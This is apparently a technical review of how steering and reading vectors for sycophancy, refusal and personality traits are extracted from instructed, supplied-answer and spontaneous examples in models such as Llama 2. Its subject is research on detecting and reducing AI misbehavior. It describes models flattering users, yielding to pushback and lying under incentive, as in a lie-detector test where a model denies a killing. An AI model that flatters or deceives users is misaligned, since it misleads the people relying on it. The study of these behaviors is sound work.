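# Instructed and spontaneous behavior as sources of steering and reading directions for sycophancy, refusal and personality traits

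## How a direction is extracted, and three ways to obtain the behavior

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them in stages, and turns the result back into text. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, refusing a request or displaying a personality trait, correspond roughly to directions in the space of those numbers. To find a direction, researchers average the model's internal states when the behavior is present and subtract the average when it is absent. They can use the resulting vector to check for the behavior (reading), or add it to or subtract it from the model's internal state to strengthen or weaken the behavior (steering).

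Extracting a direction requires examples of the behavior, which a researcher can get in three ways. For sycophancy, the researcher can instruct the model to flatter, write a flattering answer for it, or collect cases where it flatters someone without being instructed to. Whether all three give the same direction is not well settled, because most direct comparisons are between instructed behavior and researcher-written answers and leave out spontaneous behavior.

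### Activations and the difference of means

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token begins as a vector, and that vector passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two main components: attention, which brings in information from earlier token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither component overwrites the vector. As Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, sets out, each adds its output to what is already there:

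$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position an activation. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) worked with Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, in which each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. An answer of a hundred tokens produces thousands of activations, so anyone who wants a single activation for that answer has to pick a layer and a position first.

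Suppose that choice made. Let $P$ be a set of examples that show the behavior and $N$ a set that do not, and let $a_\ell(x)$ be the activation of example $x$ at layer $\ell$. The difference of means is

$$d_\ell = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} a_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} a_\ell(x)$$

If the examples come in matched pairs, this equals the average difference within pairs, as Braun points out. A model's own responses, sorted after they are generated, are usually not paired, so only the formula above applies.

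Averaging removes accidental variation but keeps any systematic difference between $P$ and $N$, wanted or unwanted. If every flattering example were also longer, or polite in a different style, the vector would include that difference too. This causes most of the difficulty in comparing sources.

The experiments assume that a single vector can represent a behavior. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent human-interpretable features as directions. Braun distinguishes a weak version, in which this is approximately true of some features, from a strong version, in which it is true of nearly all features, and judges the strong version almost certainly false for current language models. The weak version is enough for the experiments to make sense.

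### Reading and steering

To read with a direction, a researcher takes the dot product of $d$ with a new activation. A high score suggests the behavior is present. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used a refusal vector to score a response to a user who wanted help breaking into a friend's Instagram account. The words "I cannot help" scored positive, and the words describing the break-in scored negative.

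To steer, the researcher changes the activation while the model writes:

$$a \;\mapsto\; a + \lambda d$$

A positive multiplier $\lambda$ pushes the model toward the behavior, and a negative one pushes it away. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the added vector carries forward into every later layer. Panickssery and colleagues add their vector at every token position after the user's prompt. In one test, a user proposes eating only dessert. When they add the sycophancy vector at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B with a multiplier of 2, the model generates a reply calling this a great idea. With a multiplier of −2, it declines to recommend the diet and mentions sugar, calories and fat.

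Steering was less reliable than the dessert example suggests. On multiple-choice questions in the larger 13B model, subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the probability, to 0.60. Other behaviors responded as intended. For refusal, subtracting the vector lowered the probability from 0.78 to 0.56, and adding it raised the probability to 0.86. Large multipliers also damaged text quality, so a steering result means little without a check that the output is still coherent.

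A vector can be good for reading and poor for steering, or the reverse. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, compared several ways of finding a direction for utility, meaning how desirable a described situation is, in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, read utility most accurately, but adding or subtracting its direction hardly changed what the model wrote. A classifier can use any cue that separates the two groups, including cues that the later layers don't depend on. The difference of means did well at both tasks, which is one reason it is popular.

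A large average gap between the two groups also doesn't guarantee strong steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviors between the size of the mean activation difference and the quality of steering. Braun found that behaviors steer more reliably when the two groups separate well along the direction. These results need not conflict, because groups can be far apart on average and still overlap a lot.

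### Three sources for one flattering answer

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) defines sycophancy as "prioritizing the user's approval over truth and genuine helpfulness". This covers both praising mediocre work and giving in to a user who pushes back. Suppose a user sends a clumsy poem and asks whether it is ready for a magazine. A sycophantic answer would be that the poem is wonderful and should go out today, while a frank one would be that two of the rhymes fail and the ending needs rewriting. There are three ways to get activations for the sycophantic answer.

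In **an instructed contrast**, the researcher writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message, telling the model to flatter. In a second run, the researcher tells it to be frank or gives no system prompt. The model answers the poet in both conditions, and the researcher subtracts one set of activations from the other. Trait vectors, also called persona vectors, are extracted from system prompts in this way, and Lambert (2026) covers them in a section of his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The system prompt can also name a role and leave the trait implicit. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses vectors for roles such as skeptic, judge and peacekeeper, extracted from the model's responses in each role after filtering out those that didn't stay in it.

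The flattering run includes an instruction to flatter, while the frank run includes a different instruction or none. In the flattering run, the model is also following an instruction and playing a part. These differences are systematic, so subtracting one run from the other doesn't remove them. An instructed vector for flattery may therefore partly represent being told to flatter, and the extraction data can't be used to separate this from flattery itself.

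**A supplied-answer contrast** does not instruct the model to behave a certain way. The researcher writes a flattering reply into one copy of the transcript and a frank reply into another, then runs the model on both. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method of Panickssery and colleagues, uses a minimal version of this. Each example is a multiple-choice question, and the two transcripts differ only in the answer letter, A or B. For sycophancy, the user typically introduces himself and states an opinion, and one option agrees with him. Because the question is the same in both transcripts, its content should cancel out in the subtraction.

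The two transcripts in a pair end in different letters, so subtracting their activations leaves the effect of the letter as well as that of the behavior. Panickssery and colleagues report that activations always separate by letter under this format, and that in a usable dataset they should also separate by behavior. The separation by behavior appeared about a third of the way through the layers. Randomly assigning the behavior to A or B averages out the effect of the letter over many pairs. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) removes it within each pair by reordering the options so that both transcripts end in the same letter. The two questions are then no longer identical, because their options are in a different order.

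A deeper difficulty is that the model might never have written the supplied answer. Panickssery and colleagues let the model continue after a sycophantic answer letter and found that it went on to justify agreement "even in cases where it would typically disagree". They reasonably take this as a sign that the format evokes the behavior, but it is equally a sign that the format does so where the model would not otherwise have shown it. The wording of supplied text matters too. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compared three difference-of-means vectors for giving way on exam questions. The best at steering came from replies to which the researchers had added a short sentence, either an apology for the mistake or an expression of confidence in the earlier answer. This suggests that much of the vector's steering effect comes from an explicit statement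 of agreement or disagreement.

For **a spontaneous contrast**, the researcher sends the model the poem and many other requests without telling it how to behave or scripting its answers. A human or another model then sorts the responses into sycophantic and frank.

User pressure belongs under this heading. The poet may mention that all her friends loved the poem, or reply to a frank verdict with "Are you sure?". Either puts pressure on the model, but nobody has ordered it to yield, and on another occasion it might stand firm. (A poet who writes "just tell me it's good" has given an order, and her case belongs with the instructed contrasts.) *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) uses a challenge of the "are you sure?" kind as its simplest form of pushback. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) puts the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark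 built around common misconceptions, to a model, challenges its answers, and counts how often it gives way:

$$\text{sycophancy rate} = \frac{\text{first answer correct, second answer wrong}}{\text{first answer correct}}$$

A stated opinion can also appear in a supplied-answer contrast, as in the multiple-choice questions above. The source depends on who produced the answer and whether anyone instructed the model to give it.

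Spontaneous examples are the closest to what people usually want to detect or prevent, but the two groups being compared contain different questions. A model may give way mostly on questions it was already unsure about, and then the questions in that group will be more obscure than those where it holds firm. The difference of means will include that uncertainty, and probably some subject matter. The problem is worst when the model always chooses the most probable next token, as it does in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, because a repeated question then always gets the same answer and can only fall into one group. Sampling many answers to each question and keeping only the questions that produced both outcomes would remove much of the difference, but it would also discard every question on which the model is consistent.

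With any of the three methods, the sycophancy vector may represent agreement in general, because sycophantic answers agree with the user and frank ones often do not. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that nearly equal shares of a sycophancy steering direction lie in the space occupied by sycophantic agreement and the space occupied by agreement with true statements, with a ratio of 0.94. The remedy is to include examples in which the user is right.

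### Where instructed reading vectors came from

The use of instructions to obtain a reading vector goes back to Zou and colleagues, whose honesty experiment combined instructions with existing text. In the user's turn, they told the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. They filled the assistant's turn with a true statement from an existing dataset, cutting it off at successive tokens to record an activation at each. The same statement appeared under both instructions, so even the "dishonest" activations came from true text. Because only the instruction differed, the vector could represent only the instruction or its effects inside the model.

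The direction here is the first principal component of the differences between paired activations, the single direction along which those differences vary most, rather than the plain difference of means. It separated honest from dishonest instructions with over 90% accuracy on examples held out from the extraction.

Zou and colleagues also tested scenarios in which the model had an incentive to lie but was not instructed to. In one it admitted to copying homework, and in another it denied having killed a person. A plot of the readings by layer and token showed visibly more dishonesty in the second scenario, but they reported no accuracy figure to compare with the 90%. They also noticed that their lie detector responded when the model was merely discussing the consequences of lying, as in an answer where a student considers inventing a better grade and then reports the true one. This is what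 one would expect of a vector that tracks partly the idea of dishonesty and only partly the act. The experiment gave good reason to think that something carries over from instructed to spontaneous behavior, but it did not measure how much.

### What a cosine can hide

The obvious way to compare two directions is to measure the angle between them. The cosine similarity of vectors $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

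which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Two small examples show how badly it can mislead when each vector is a trait plus something that came with the source.

Suppose we extract one sycophancy vector from an instructed contrast and another from a spontaneous one. Both have a trait component of length 3 along the same axis. The instructed vector also has a component of length 4 from the instruction, and the spontaneous vector has one of length 4 from the difference between questions. If these three directions are mutually perpendicular, the vectors are $(3,4,0)$ and $(3,0,4)$, each of length 5. Their dot product is 9, so their cosine is only $9/25 = 0.36$, but with equal multipliers both vectors move the trait by the same amount.

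Two unrelated traits, such as sycophancy and pessimism, can have similar vectors when each is extracted from an instructed contrast. If each vector has its own trait part of length 3 and both share a part of length 4 from the instruction, the vectors are $(3,0,4)$ and $(0,3,4)$. Their cosine is $16/25 = 0.64$, which looks like substantial agreement even though the traits have nothing in common.

Reading and steering give different results for the same vectors. If we use the first vector, scaled to length 1, to read the examples the second vector was extracted from, the two groups' average scores differ by 5 times the cosine between the vectors.

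| | Cosine | Gap in reading scores, using the other vector (own vector: 5) | Shift in the trait when steering with the other vector (own vector: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different sources | 0.36 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Different traits, same source | 0.64 | 3.2 | 0 |

The sycophancy vector detects pessimism rather well here because the pessimistic examples came with an order and the others did not. The gap between its readings on pessimistic and cheerful text would fall to zero if neither came with an order. A successful reading on data from the same kind of source as the extraction data is therefore weak evidence that a vector measures its trait. The examples assume that the source components do not affect the trait. This may not hold in a real model, where a component for "under orders" might itself make the model more compliant or have an unrelated, unwelcome effect.

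Cosines also need a baseline. The cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the standard deviation is about $1/64$, or 0.016, so about 95% of random pairs have cosines between −0.03 and 0.03. By this standard, the cosine of 0.36 is 23 standard deviations from chance, and even a cosine of 0.1 would be more than 6.

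Real activations are less evenly spread than that. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a handful of "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine between any two tokens. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) compares the average cosines of real models with those of evenly random vectors of the same dimension, to show which values are unusual. Subtracting two averages removes an offset that all activations share, but it does not make the remaining variation even. If nearly all of that variation were spread evenly over 100 dimensions, chance cosines would have a standard deviation of about 0.1, and a value of 0.2 would be unremarkable. For a related purpose, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes better baselines, which use differences between two real activations or between two random vectors with the same pattern of variation as real ones.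 Comparisons of extracted directions could use similar baselines, and a reported cosine of 0.1 or 0.2 is hard to interpret without one.

### Geometry, reading and steering as separate tests

The worked examples are artificial, but real vectors can also point in different directions and have similar effects. Braun compared seven prompt formats on the same behaviors and got vectors that pointed in distinct directions but steered about equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) offer this explanation in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For small changes, the effect of a vector $v$ on the model's output is approximately $Jv$, where $J$ is the matrix of sensitivities of the output to the activation. If some vector $v_0$ has no effect, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then $J(v + v_0) = Jv$, and $v$ and $v + v_0$ steer alike even if they point in very different directions.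 If the source part of a vector had no effect in this way, it would lower the cosine without changing what the model writes.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument is sound within its approximation, but their experiment is less convincing. For five traits in two models, they compared a difference-of-means vector with a principal component from the same prompts. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and the trait scores of the steered texts differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations in every case. Venkatesh and Kurapath consider the pair at −0.54, for sentiment in a Llama model, the most striking. But if two vectors pointing in largely opposite directions produce the same sentiment, the simplest explanation is that neither had much effect. Equal scores show that two vectors are equivalent only if each one alone moved the score away from its unsteered level.

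The cosine between two vectors sometimes matches how well one can replace the other in steering. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) extracted separate vectors for sycophancy about facts and about opinions, which are two kinds of sycophancy rather than two sources. In Gemma-3-12B-IT the vectors had a cosine of 0.84, and each steered the other kind about as well as its own. Swapping the vectors worked poorly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the range over which steering moved opinion sycophancy shrank from 59% to 19%, and the range for factual sycophancy shrank from 22% to 11%.

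An instructed and a spontaneous direction can agree in three ways, and agreement in one does not imply agreement in the others. They agree geometrically if their cosine similarity is higher than that between unrelated differences of real activations. They agree for reading if the direction from one source separates examples from the other, provided those examples don't share the order, script or choice of questions used to make the direction. They agree for steering if the direction from one source changes behavior in the other setting about as much as that setting's own vector does, while the text stays coherent and a random vector of the same size has much less effect.

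The steering test alone can require several controls. *Don't Blame The Preferences* injects random vectors that have the same magnitude as the sycophancy vector and are nearly perpendicular to it. It also repeats its two-option evaluation with the options in reverse order, and with the vector added only to the prompt or only to the assistant's turn. Without such checks, a vector that merely made the model more likely to answer "Agree" would look like a sycophancy direction.

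## Seven prompt formats compared on 36 behaviors

Vectors extracted from instructions and from supplied answers can differ greatly for the same behavior and still steer it about equally well on average. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) showed this in Llama-2-7B-Chat by extracting vectors for 36 behaviors from seven kinds of prompt. Braun's master's thesis, completed in June 2025 and posted online in 2026, extends the work with the same model and behaviors.

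### One question in two formats

The behaviors come from a collection of two-choice questions that a language model wrote for testing AI assistants. Each behavior has 1,000 questions, each with one answer that shows the behavior. The 36 behaviors include openness, conscientiousness and narcissism, as well as interests, religious and political views, and tendencies that would be dangerous in a capable system, such as a wish for power. They don't include sycophancy or refusal, but *Playing Devil's Advocate* compares role vectors with CAA on sycophancy. Braun and colleagues extracted each vector from 250 questions at layer 13 and tested it on 500 others.

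The seven prompt formats are different combinations of three components. A prompt may open with an instruction that encourages or discourages the behavior, include five example questions with their answers, and end with a supplied answer to the question being asked.

One of the 36 behaviors is accepting neutral changes to one's goals. In one question for this behavior, the developers propose replacing the model's core goal with another that is equally helpful and equally dangerous, and ask what the model thinks. Option A begins "You may" and option B begins "I object". Two of the formats turn this question into the following pairs.

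| | Instruction only | Supplied answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for the behavior | An instruction to answer as someone "neutral and corrigible", then the question and both options | The question and both options, then the letter A |
| Prompt against the behavior | An instruction that discourages such changes, then the same question and options | The question and both options, then the letter B |
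| Position of the activation | The last token of the prompt, just before the model picks a letter | The supplied letter |

In the instruction-only format, the activation comes before any answer, so the vector includes every pair, whether or not the model would have followed the instruction. The format with only worked examples is harder to classify as instructed or spontaneous, because the prompt contains no instruction but the researchers wrote the example answers that suggest the behavior.

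The experiment tested seven of the eight possible combinations of instructions, examples and supplied answers. It omitted the plain question with nothing added. With that format, the two prompts in a pair would be identical, and subtracting their activations would give zero. Getting a vector from plain questions would have required a contrast between the model's spontaneous responses. No format used the model's own responses, so the results compare these three components only with one another.

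### Similar effects from dissimilar vectors

All the vectors faced the same test, which used plain questions without instructions or worked examples. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores to probabilities. If $y^+$ is the answer that shows the behavior and $y^-$ the other one, the measure of steering is

$$m = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-), \qquad \Delta m = m_{\text{steered}} - m_{\text{unsteered}}$$

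An increase of 1 in $m$ multiplies the odds of $y^+$ against $y^-$ by about 2.7.

Vectors from every format raised $m$ on average across the 36 behaviors, and no format clearly outperformed the others. The size of the effect depended much more on the behavior than on the format. For the six behaviors that steered best, the mean $\Delta m$ was between 2.12 and 3.15, which multiplies the odds by roughly 8 to 23. For the six that steered worst, vectors from some formats lowered $m$ on average. Behaviors that steered well with one format usually steered well with the others, and Braun found that the correlation between two formats across behaviors was often above 0.8.

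The directions agreed much less than the effects.

| Formats compared | Cosines between vectors for the same behavior |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.07 to 0.86 |
| The four with a supplied answer | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| The three that add an instruction, examples or both to a supplied answer | 0.61 to 0.86 |
| The three without a supplied answer | 0.32 to 0.44 |

Sampling error can't explain this spread. When Braun and colleagues repeatedly drew 200 to 500 examples in a single format, the resulting vectors had cosine similarities above 0.99 with one another.

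They point out that token position is a confound. In formats without a supplied answer, the activation comes from the last token of the prompt, where the model is working out which letter to write. In formats with one, it comes from the answer letter, where the model is predicting what follows, probably a closing parenthesis. These are different computations, so the change of position alone could lower the cosine. The lowest value, 0.07, must come from a pair of formats that differ in position, because every pair that shares a position has a cosine of at least 0.25. This value is therefore poor evidence that the model represents a behavior differently when it is instructed than when an answer is supplied.

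The confound does not affect comparisons at the same position, and these cosines are also well below 1. The three formats without a supplied answer all use the last prompt token, and no pair has a cosine above 0.44. Among the four formats with a supplied answer, the three that also contain an instruction or examples have cosines of at least 0.61 with one another, so the value of 0.25 must come from comparing the plain supplied-answer format with one of those three. Both use the same position and the same letters, so the added text must have changed the vector's direction.

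As a rough estimate, suppose the extra text adds a component perpendicular to the plain supplied-answer vector and changes nothing else. That component would have to be $\sqrt{1/0.25^2 - 1} \approx 3.9$ times as long as the plain vector to lower the cosine to 0.25. Most of the combined vector would then come from the instruction or the examples, even though it steers no better on average than the plain one. Real activations may not add this simply, but the estimate is consistent with the concern that an instructed vector can consist largely of components that have little to do with the behavior.

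The finding that the formats steer equally well is less certain than the finding that their vectors point in different directions. Braun and colleagues did not test statistically whether one format steers better than another. They also used a multiplier of 1 for most of their experiments and do not describe scaling vectors from different formats to the same length, so a format could do well because its vectors were longer. Braun adds that the test questions resemble the supplied-answer format, which may have favored vectors from that format. But the model picks its letter at the last prompt token, where the instruction-only activations came from, so the test may have favored the instruction-only vectors too.

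The test involves some transfer for instructed vectors, because they came from prompts that contained instructions and changed the model's choices on questions that contained none. But the model chose only between two letters, and the experiment included no vector from spontaneous answers to compare the size of the change with.

### Samples that move the wrong way

Averages hide a good deal of failure. On about a third of the test questions, steering lowered $m$ when it should have raised it. The share ran from 29% to 43% depending on the format, and from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior. At 50%, adding the vector is as likely to push an answer away from the behavior as toward it. (The model need not switch answers in these cases. It only has to lean further away from $y^+$ than it did before.)

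The formats do not fail on the same questions. Braun found that their effects correlated much less across individual questions than across behaviors, and that the format with only worked examples correlated negatively with many of the others. If the vectors shared one effective component and differed only in parts that had no influence on the output, as in the account by Venkatesh and Kurapath, they would shift the answer to each question by about the same amount. They do not, so this can't fully explain the equal averages. At least some of the differences between the vectors must affect the answers and largely average out over many questions. Two vectors with the same average effect on a behavior may therefore be poor substitutes for each other on a particular question.

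Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, had found the same kind of failure a year earlier with supplied-answer vectors. They tested two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, on 40 datasets, including one on sycophancy. For several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions. The answer token was part of the cause. Some behaviors were easier to steer when A was the answer showing the behavior and others when B was, and steering toward "Yes" tended to work better than steering toward "No".

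Tan and colleagues balanced the letters and the yes-or-no answers in the data for their vectors, but the model still responded more strongly to the vector in some cases than in others. Correcting for the model's ordinary preference for one letter does not help either, because it changes the starting value of $m$ but not the size of the shift. These biases explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

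### Vectors under changed system prompts

Tan and colleagues also tested whether a vector still works when the prompt around the question changes. Their ordinary system prompt describes a helpful, honest and concise assistant. The altered versions include a short statement that encourages or discourages the behavior, either in place of the system prompt or before the user's message. For sycophancy, the statement tells the model either that it is a sycophant or that it is not.

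Unlike in the instructed contrasts of Braun and colleagues, both transcripts in each of Tan and colleagues' pairs carry the same statement, and only the supplied answer changes. The instruction changes the context in which the model processes the two answers, but the vector does not directly measure the difference between telling the model to do something and telling it not to.

To compare settings, Tan and colleagues first defined steerability $s$ as the slope of the average $m$ against the multiplier, over seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. If $v_A$ is the vector from setting $A$ and $v_B$ the vector from setting $B$, then

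$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, B)}{s(v_B, B)}$$

gives the effect of the imported vector in setting $B$ as a share of the effect of that setting's own vector. They rescaled the vectors to a common length first, so that a longer vector would not look like a better one.

The vectors transferred fairly well between prompt formats. Vectors from the ordinary setting were tested on prompts whose user message encouraged or discouraged the behavior, and vectors made under one system prompt were tested on prompts where the user said the opposite. Behaviors that steered well in the original setting usually steered well in the new one, with a rank correlation of 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen. The effects were weaker on average after the change, particularly in Qwen. This is compatible with a high rank correlation, which only means that the order of the behaviors was similar.

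Transfer was worse when the unsteered model behaved more differently in the two settings. The rank correlation between this gap in behavior and $s_{\text{rel}}$ was −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. The gap predicted the angle between the vectors much better, with correlations of −0.63 and −0.86 for their cosine. So the vectors' direction followed the change of setting more closely than steering did, similar to the result across the seven formats. The worse transfer is a problem for instructed vectors, because an instruction that produces a behavior the model rarely shows creates this gap between the setting the vector comes from and the setting where it would be used.

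### Agreement and separation as predictors

Since the format made little difference to average success, Braun and colleagues looked for properties of the data that would predict which behaviors steer well. They used only the plain supplied-answer format for this analysis.

Their first predictor is agreement among the individual differences. Let $\Delta_i$ be the activation with the behavior minus the activation without it for question $i$, and let the steering vector $s$ be the average of all $n$ differences. Agreement is the mean cosine between the individual differences and $s$. If the differences all have the same length $r$, it has a simple form:

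$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\Delta_i, s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\Delta_i \cdot s}{r\,\|s\|} = \frac{\|s\|}{r}$$

Differences that point in different directions cancel in the average and leave a short vector. Braun found that the individual differences were about twice as long as $s$ for the behaviors that steered best and more than four times as long for those that steered worst. By the formula, these ratios correspond to mean cosines of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. The formula is approximate here, but the lengths varied little enough within each behavior for it to be a fair guide.

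Behaviors with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer samples that moved the wrong way. Part of the link with effect size may be trivial, because at a fixed multiplier of 1, a behavior with low agreement gets a shorter vector and therefore a weaker push. The link with wrong-way samples is more informative, because for small pushes, a shorter vector should shrink the effect without reversing it.

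The second predictor is separation along the steering direction. Braun and colleagues projected every activation onto the line through the two group averages and calculated the discriminability index

$$d' = \frac{|\mu^+ - \mu^-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2\right)}}$$

where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the means of the projected groups and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ their variances. Suppose the means lie at 1 and −1. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, then $d' = 4$, and for bell-shaped groups a cutoff halfway between the means puts only about 2% of examples on the wrong side. With standard deviations of 2, $d'$ falls to 1 and the cutoff misplaces about 31%. A higher $d'$ also predicted larger effects and fewer wrong-way samples.

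In Braun's thesis, the index $d'$ correlated significantly with three other measures of how far two distributions overlap, so the result does not depend on this particular formula. Separation along the steering direction also correlated with separation along the direction of a logistic regression classifier, but its correlation with separation along the direction of linear discriminant analysis, another standard classifier, was not significant. Both classifiers separated the groups almost completely, even for behaviors for which steering worked badly. This means little because Braun projected the same 1,000 activations that he had used to fit the classifiers, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can separate nearly any 1,000 points however they are labeled.

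In the thesis, instructions also made the individual differences agree far more, but the resulting vectors were not clearly better for steering. In the instruction-only format, a vector from 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data vector for most behaviors, whereas the plain supplied-answer format needed about 100 pairs to pass 0.9. The higher agreement likely arises because every pair contains the same two instructions, which add a similar component to every difference whatever the question. Agreement may therefore be useful for comparing behaviors within one format but misleading for comparing formats. Braun cautions that the predictors are correlational, and suggests that agreement, separation and good steering may all result from the model representing the behavior along a single consistent direction.

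*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025; also titled *What Can We Actually Steer?*) found no relation between separation and steering across 50 behaviors. Each vector came from an instructed contrast at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, using five prompts for the behavior, five against it and 20 questions. GPT-4.1 scored the steered model's written answers for the trait from 0 to 100. The correlation between separation and the average trait score was −0.045 (p = 0.756).

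This result does not necessarily contradict Braun and colleagues, because the two measures of separation differ. The index $d'$ divides the gap between the groups by their spread. Bas and Novak used the gap alone, so the two cases in the example above, with $d'$ of 4 and 1, would have counted as equally separated. They also describe the gap inconsistently, in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between the trait scores of the two sets of examples, which would not be a property of the vector.

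Braun and colleagues also measured success differently from Bas and Novak, using the change from the unsteered model rather than the trait score after steering. A behavior that the model shows anyway would score well on Bas and Novak's measure even if the vector did nothing. Trait scores also depended on steering strength, rising at small multipliers and falling at larger ones, while coherence dropped throughout.

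They also found a reason to distrust the raw gap. As they added examples, the gap between the groups shrank but steering improved. An average over few examples is noisy, and noise lengthens a difference vector without improving its direction.

The kind of behavior was a better predictor of success. Steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, against 87.9 for simply telling the same model to adopt the trait, and 71.3 against 69.4 on undesirable behaviors, a category that includes sycophancy. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but cannot supply the knowledge needed to impersonate someone. A judge can give a rambling answer full marks for a trait such as neuroticism, and steering did make answers less coherent. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and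 relevance to the question fell to 44.0 with steering.

Bas and Novak did not calculate $d'$, and Braun and colleagues did not relate $d'$ to steering with instructed vectors or to steering in free text. Calculating $d'$ on the 50 behaviors and comparing it with the change in trait score relative to the unsteered model would show whether the two results are compatible.

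## Sycophancy: role instructions against labeled answers

Telling a model to play a skeptic yields a vector that can reduce sycophancy about as much as a vector from labeled sycophantic answers, even though the two are nearly perpendicular. Ishaan Kelkar and colleagues reported this in *Playing Devil's Advocate* (May 2026) for two open models, Google's Gemma 2 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. They compared vectors from role instructions with one from supplied answers, but had none from spontaneous sycophancy. The vectors may act on different mechanisms, or on the same mechanism and differ only in what else they contain.

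### The first CAA vectors for sycophancy

The supplied-answer vector dates back to a summer 2023 blog post, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*. Its author used the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no training as an assistant. She sampled 5,000 pairs of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to opinion questions and averaged the differences between their last-token activations at layer 29 of 32. Subtracting the vector made the model's TruthfulQA answers more accurate, and adding it made them less accurate. She took this as a sign that agreeing with a user's opinions and repeating common misconceptions share a direction.

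One reader of the post objected that the question comes at the end of the prompt, after the description of the person asking, so a vector could improve the answer just by making the model attend less to earlier text. The author replied that the vector had a negative dot product with tokens such as "truth" and a positive one with "agree", and that it changed the model's answer to a question about whether sounding good matters more than being correct. Her reply makes a pure attention effect unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a vector for agreement in general, which would also have a positive dot product with "agree".

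Another reader asked whether subtracting the vector made the model contrarian, and proposed testing this by having a liberal and a conservative ask the same question about the size of government. A model that was no longer sycophantic should give both the same answer, while a contrarian one would recommend small government to the liberal and big government to the conservative. A third reader wanted a comparison with unrelated vectors, because TruthfulQA questions often have two salient answers and steering with any vector might move the model from one to the other. Later tests on the chat version gave some support to the worry about contrarianism, since subtracting a sycophancy vector sometimes caused factual errors as the model became more disagreeable.

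Panickssery and colleagues developed the method into CAA and found a small effect on TruthfulQA. In the 13B chat model, subtracting the vector raised the average probability of the correct answer by 0.02, and adding it lowered the probability by 0.03. The vector did work in both directions on free-text answers from the 7B model. GPT-4 rated how far these answers put the user's beliefs above accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average rating was 0.26 with the vector subtracted, 0.58 without steering and 1.26 with the vector added.

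They also gave the 13B model a system prompt describing "an agreeable assistant that makes others feel good", which raised the probability of the sycophantic option only from 0.63 to 0.67. Subtracting the supplied-answer vector under this prompt lowered it to 0.57, about the same as subtracting it with no prompt. The vector therefore influenced the choice more than the prompt did. They did not extract a vector from the prompt, so the experiment compares the prompt and the supplied-answer vector only as ways of changing behavior.

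### How the role vectors and the CAA vector were built

Kelkar and colleagues built their CAA vector from about 2,000 pairs of answers to questions about politics and language-processing research. They took their role vectors from a public collection, in which each vector is the model's average activation in a role minus its average activation as the default assistant. They chose three critical roles (skeptic, devil's advocate and judge) and three agreeable ones (peacekeeper, pacifist and collaborator), and scaled every vector to length 1.

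The experiment tests whether a vector for a critical role also changes sycophancy. Telling a model to play a skeptic or a judge differs from telling it not to be sycophantic, because a skeptic may question a true claim as readily as a false one, and a judge may find for the user. The instructed and supplied-answer vectors therefore represent different behaviors, and that alone should put some distance between them.

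The test used 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two options. Each question appeared with its options in both orders, because Gemma had a 93% bias toward option A. Kelkar and colleagues calculated $s$ at the last token of the prompt, as the log-probability of the option matching the user's opinion minus that of the other option. This is the same kind of measure as Braun and colleagues' $m$.

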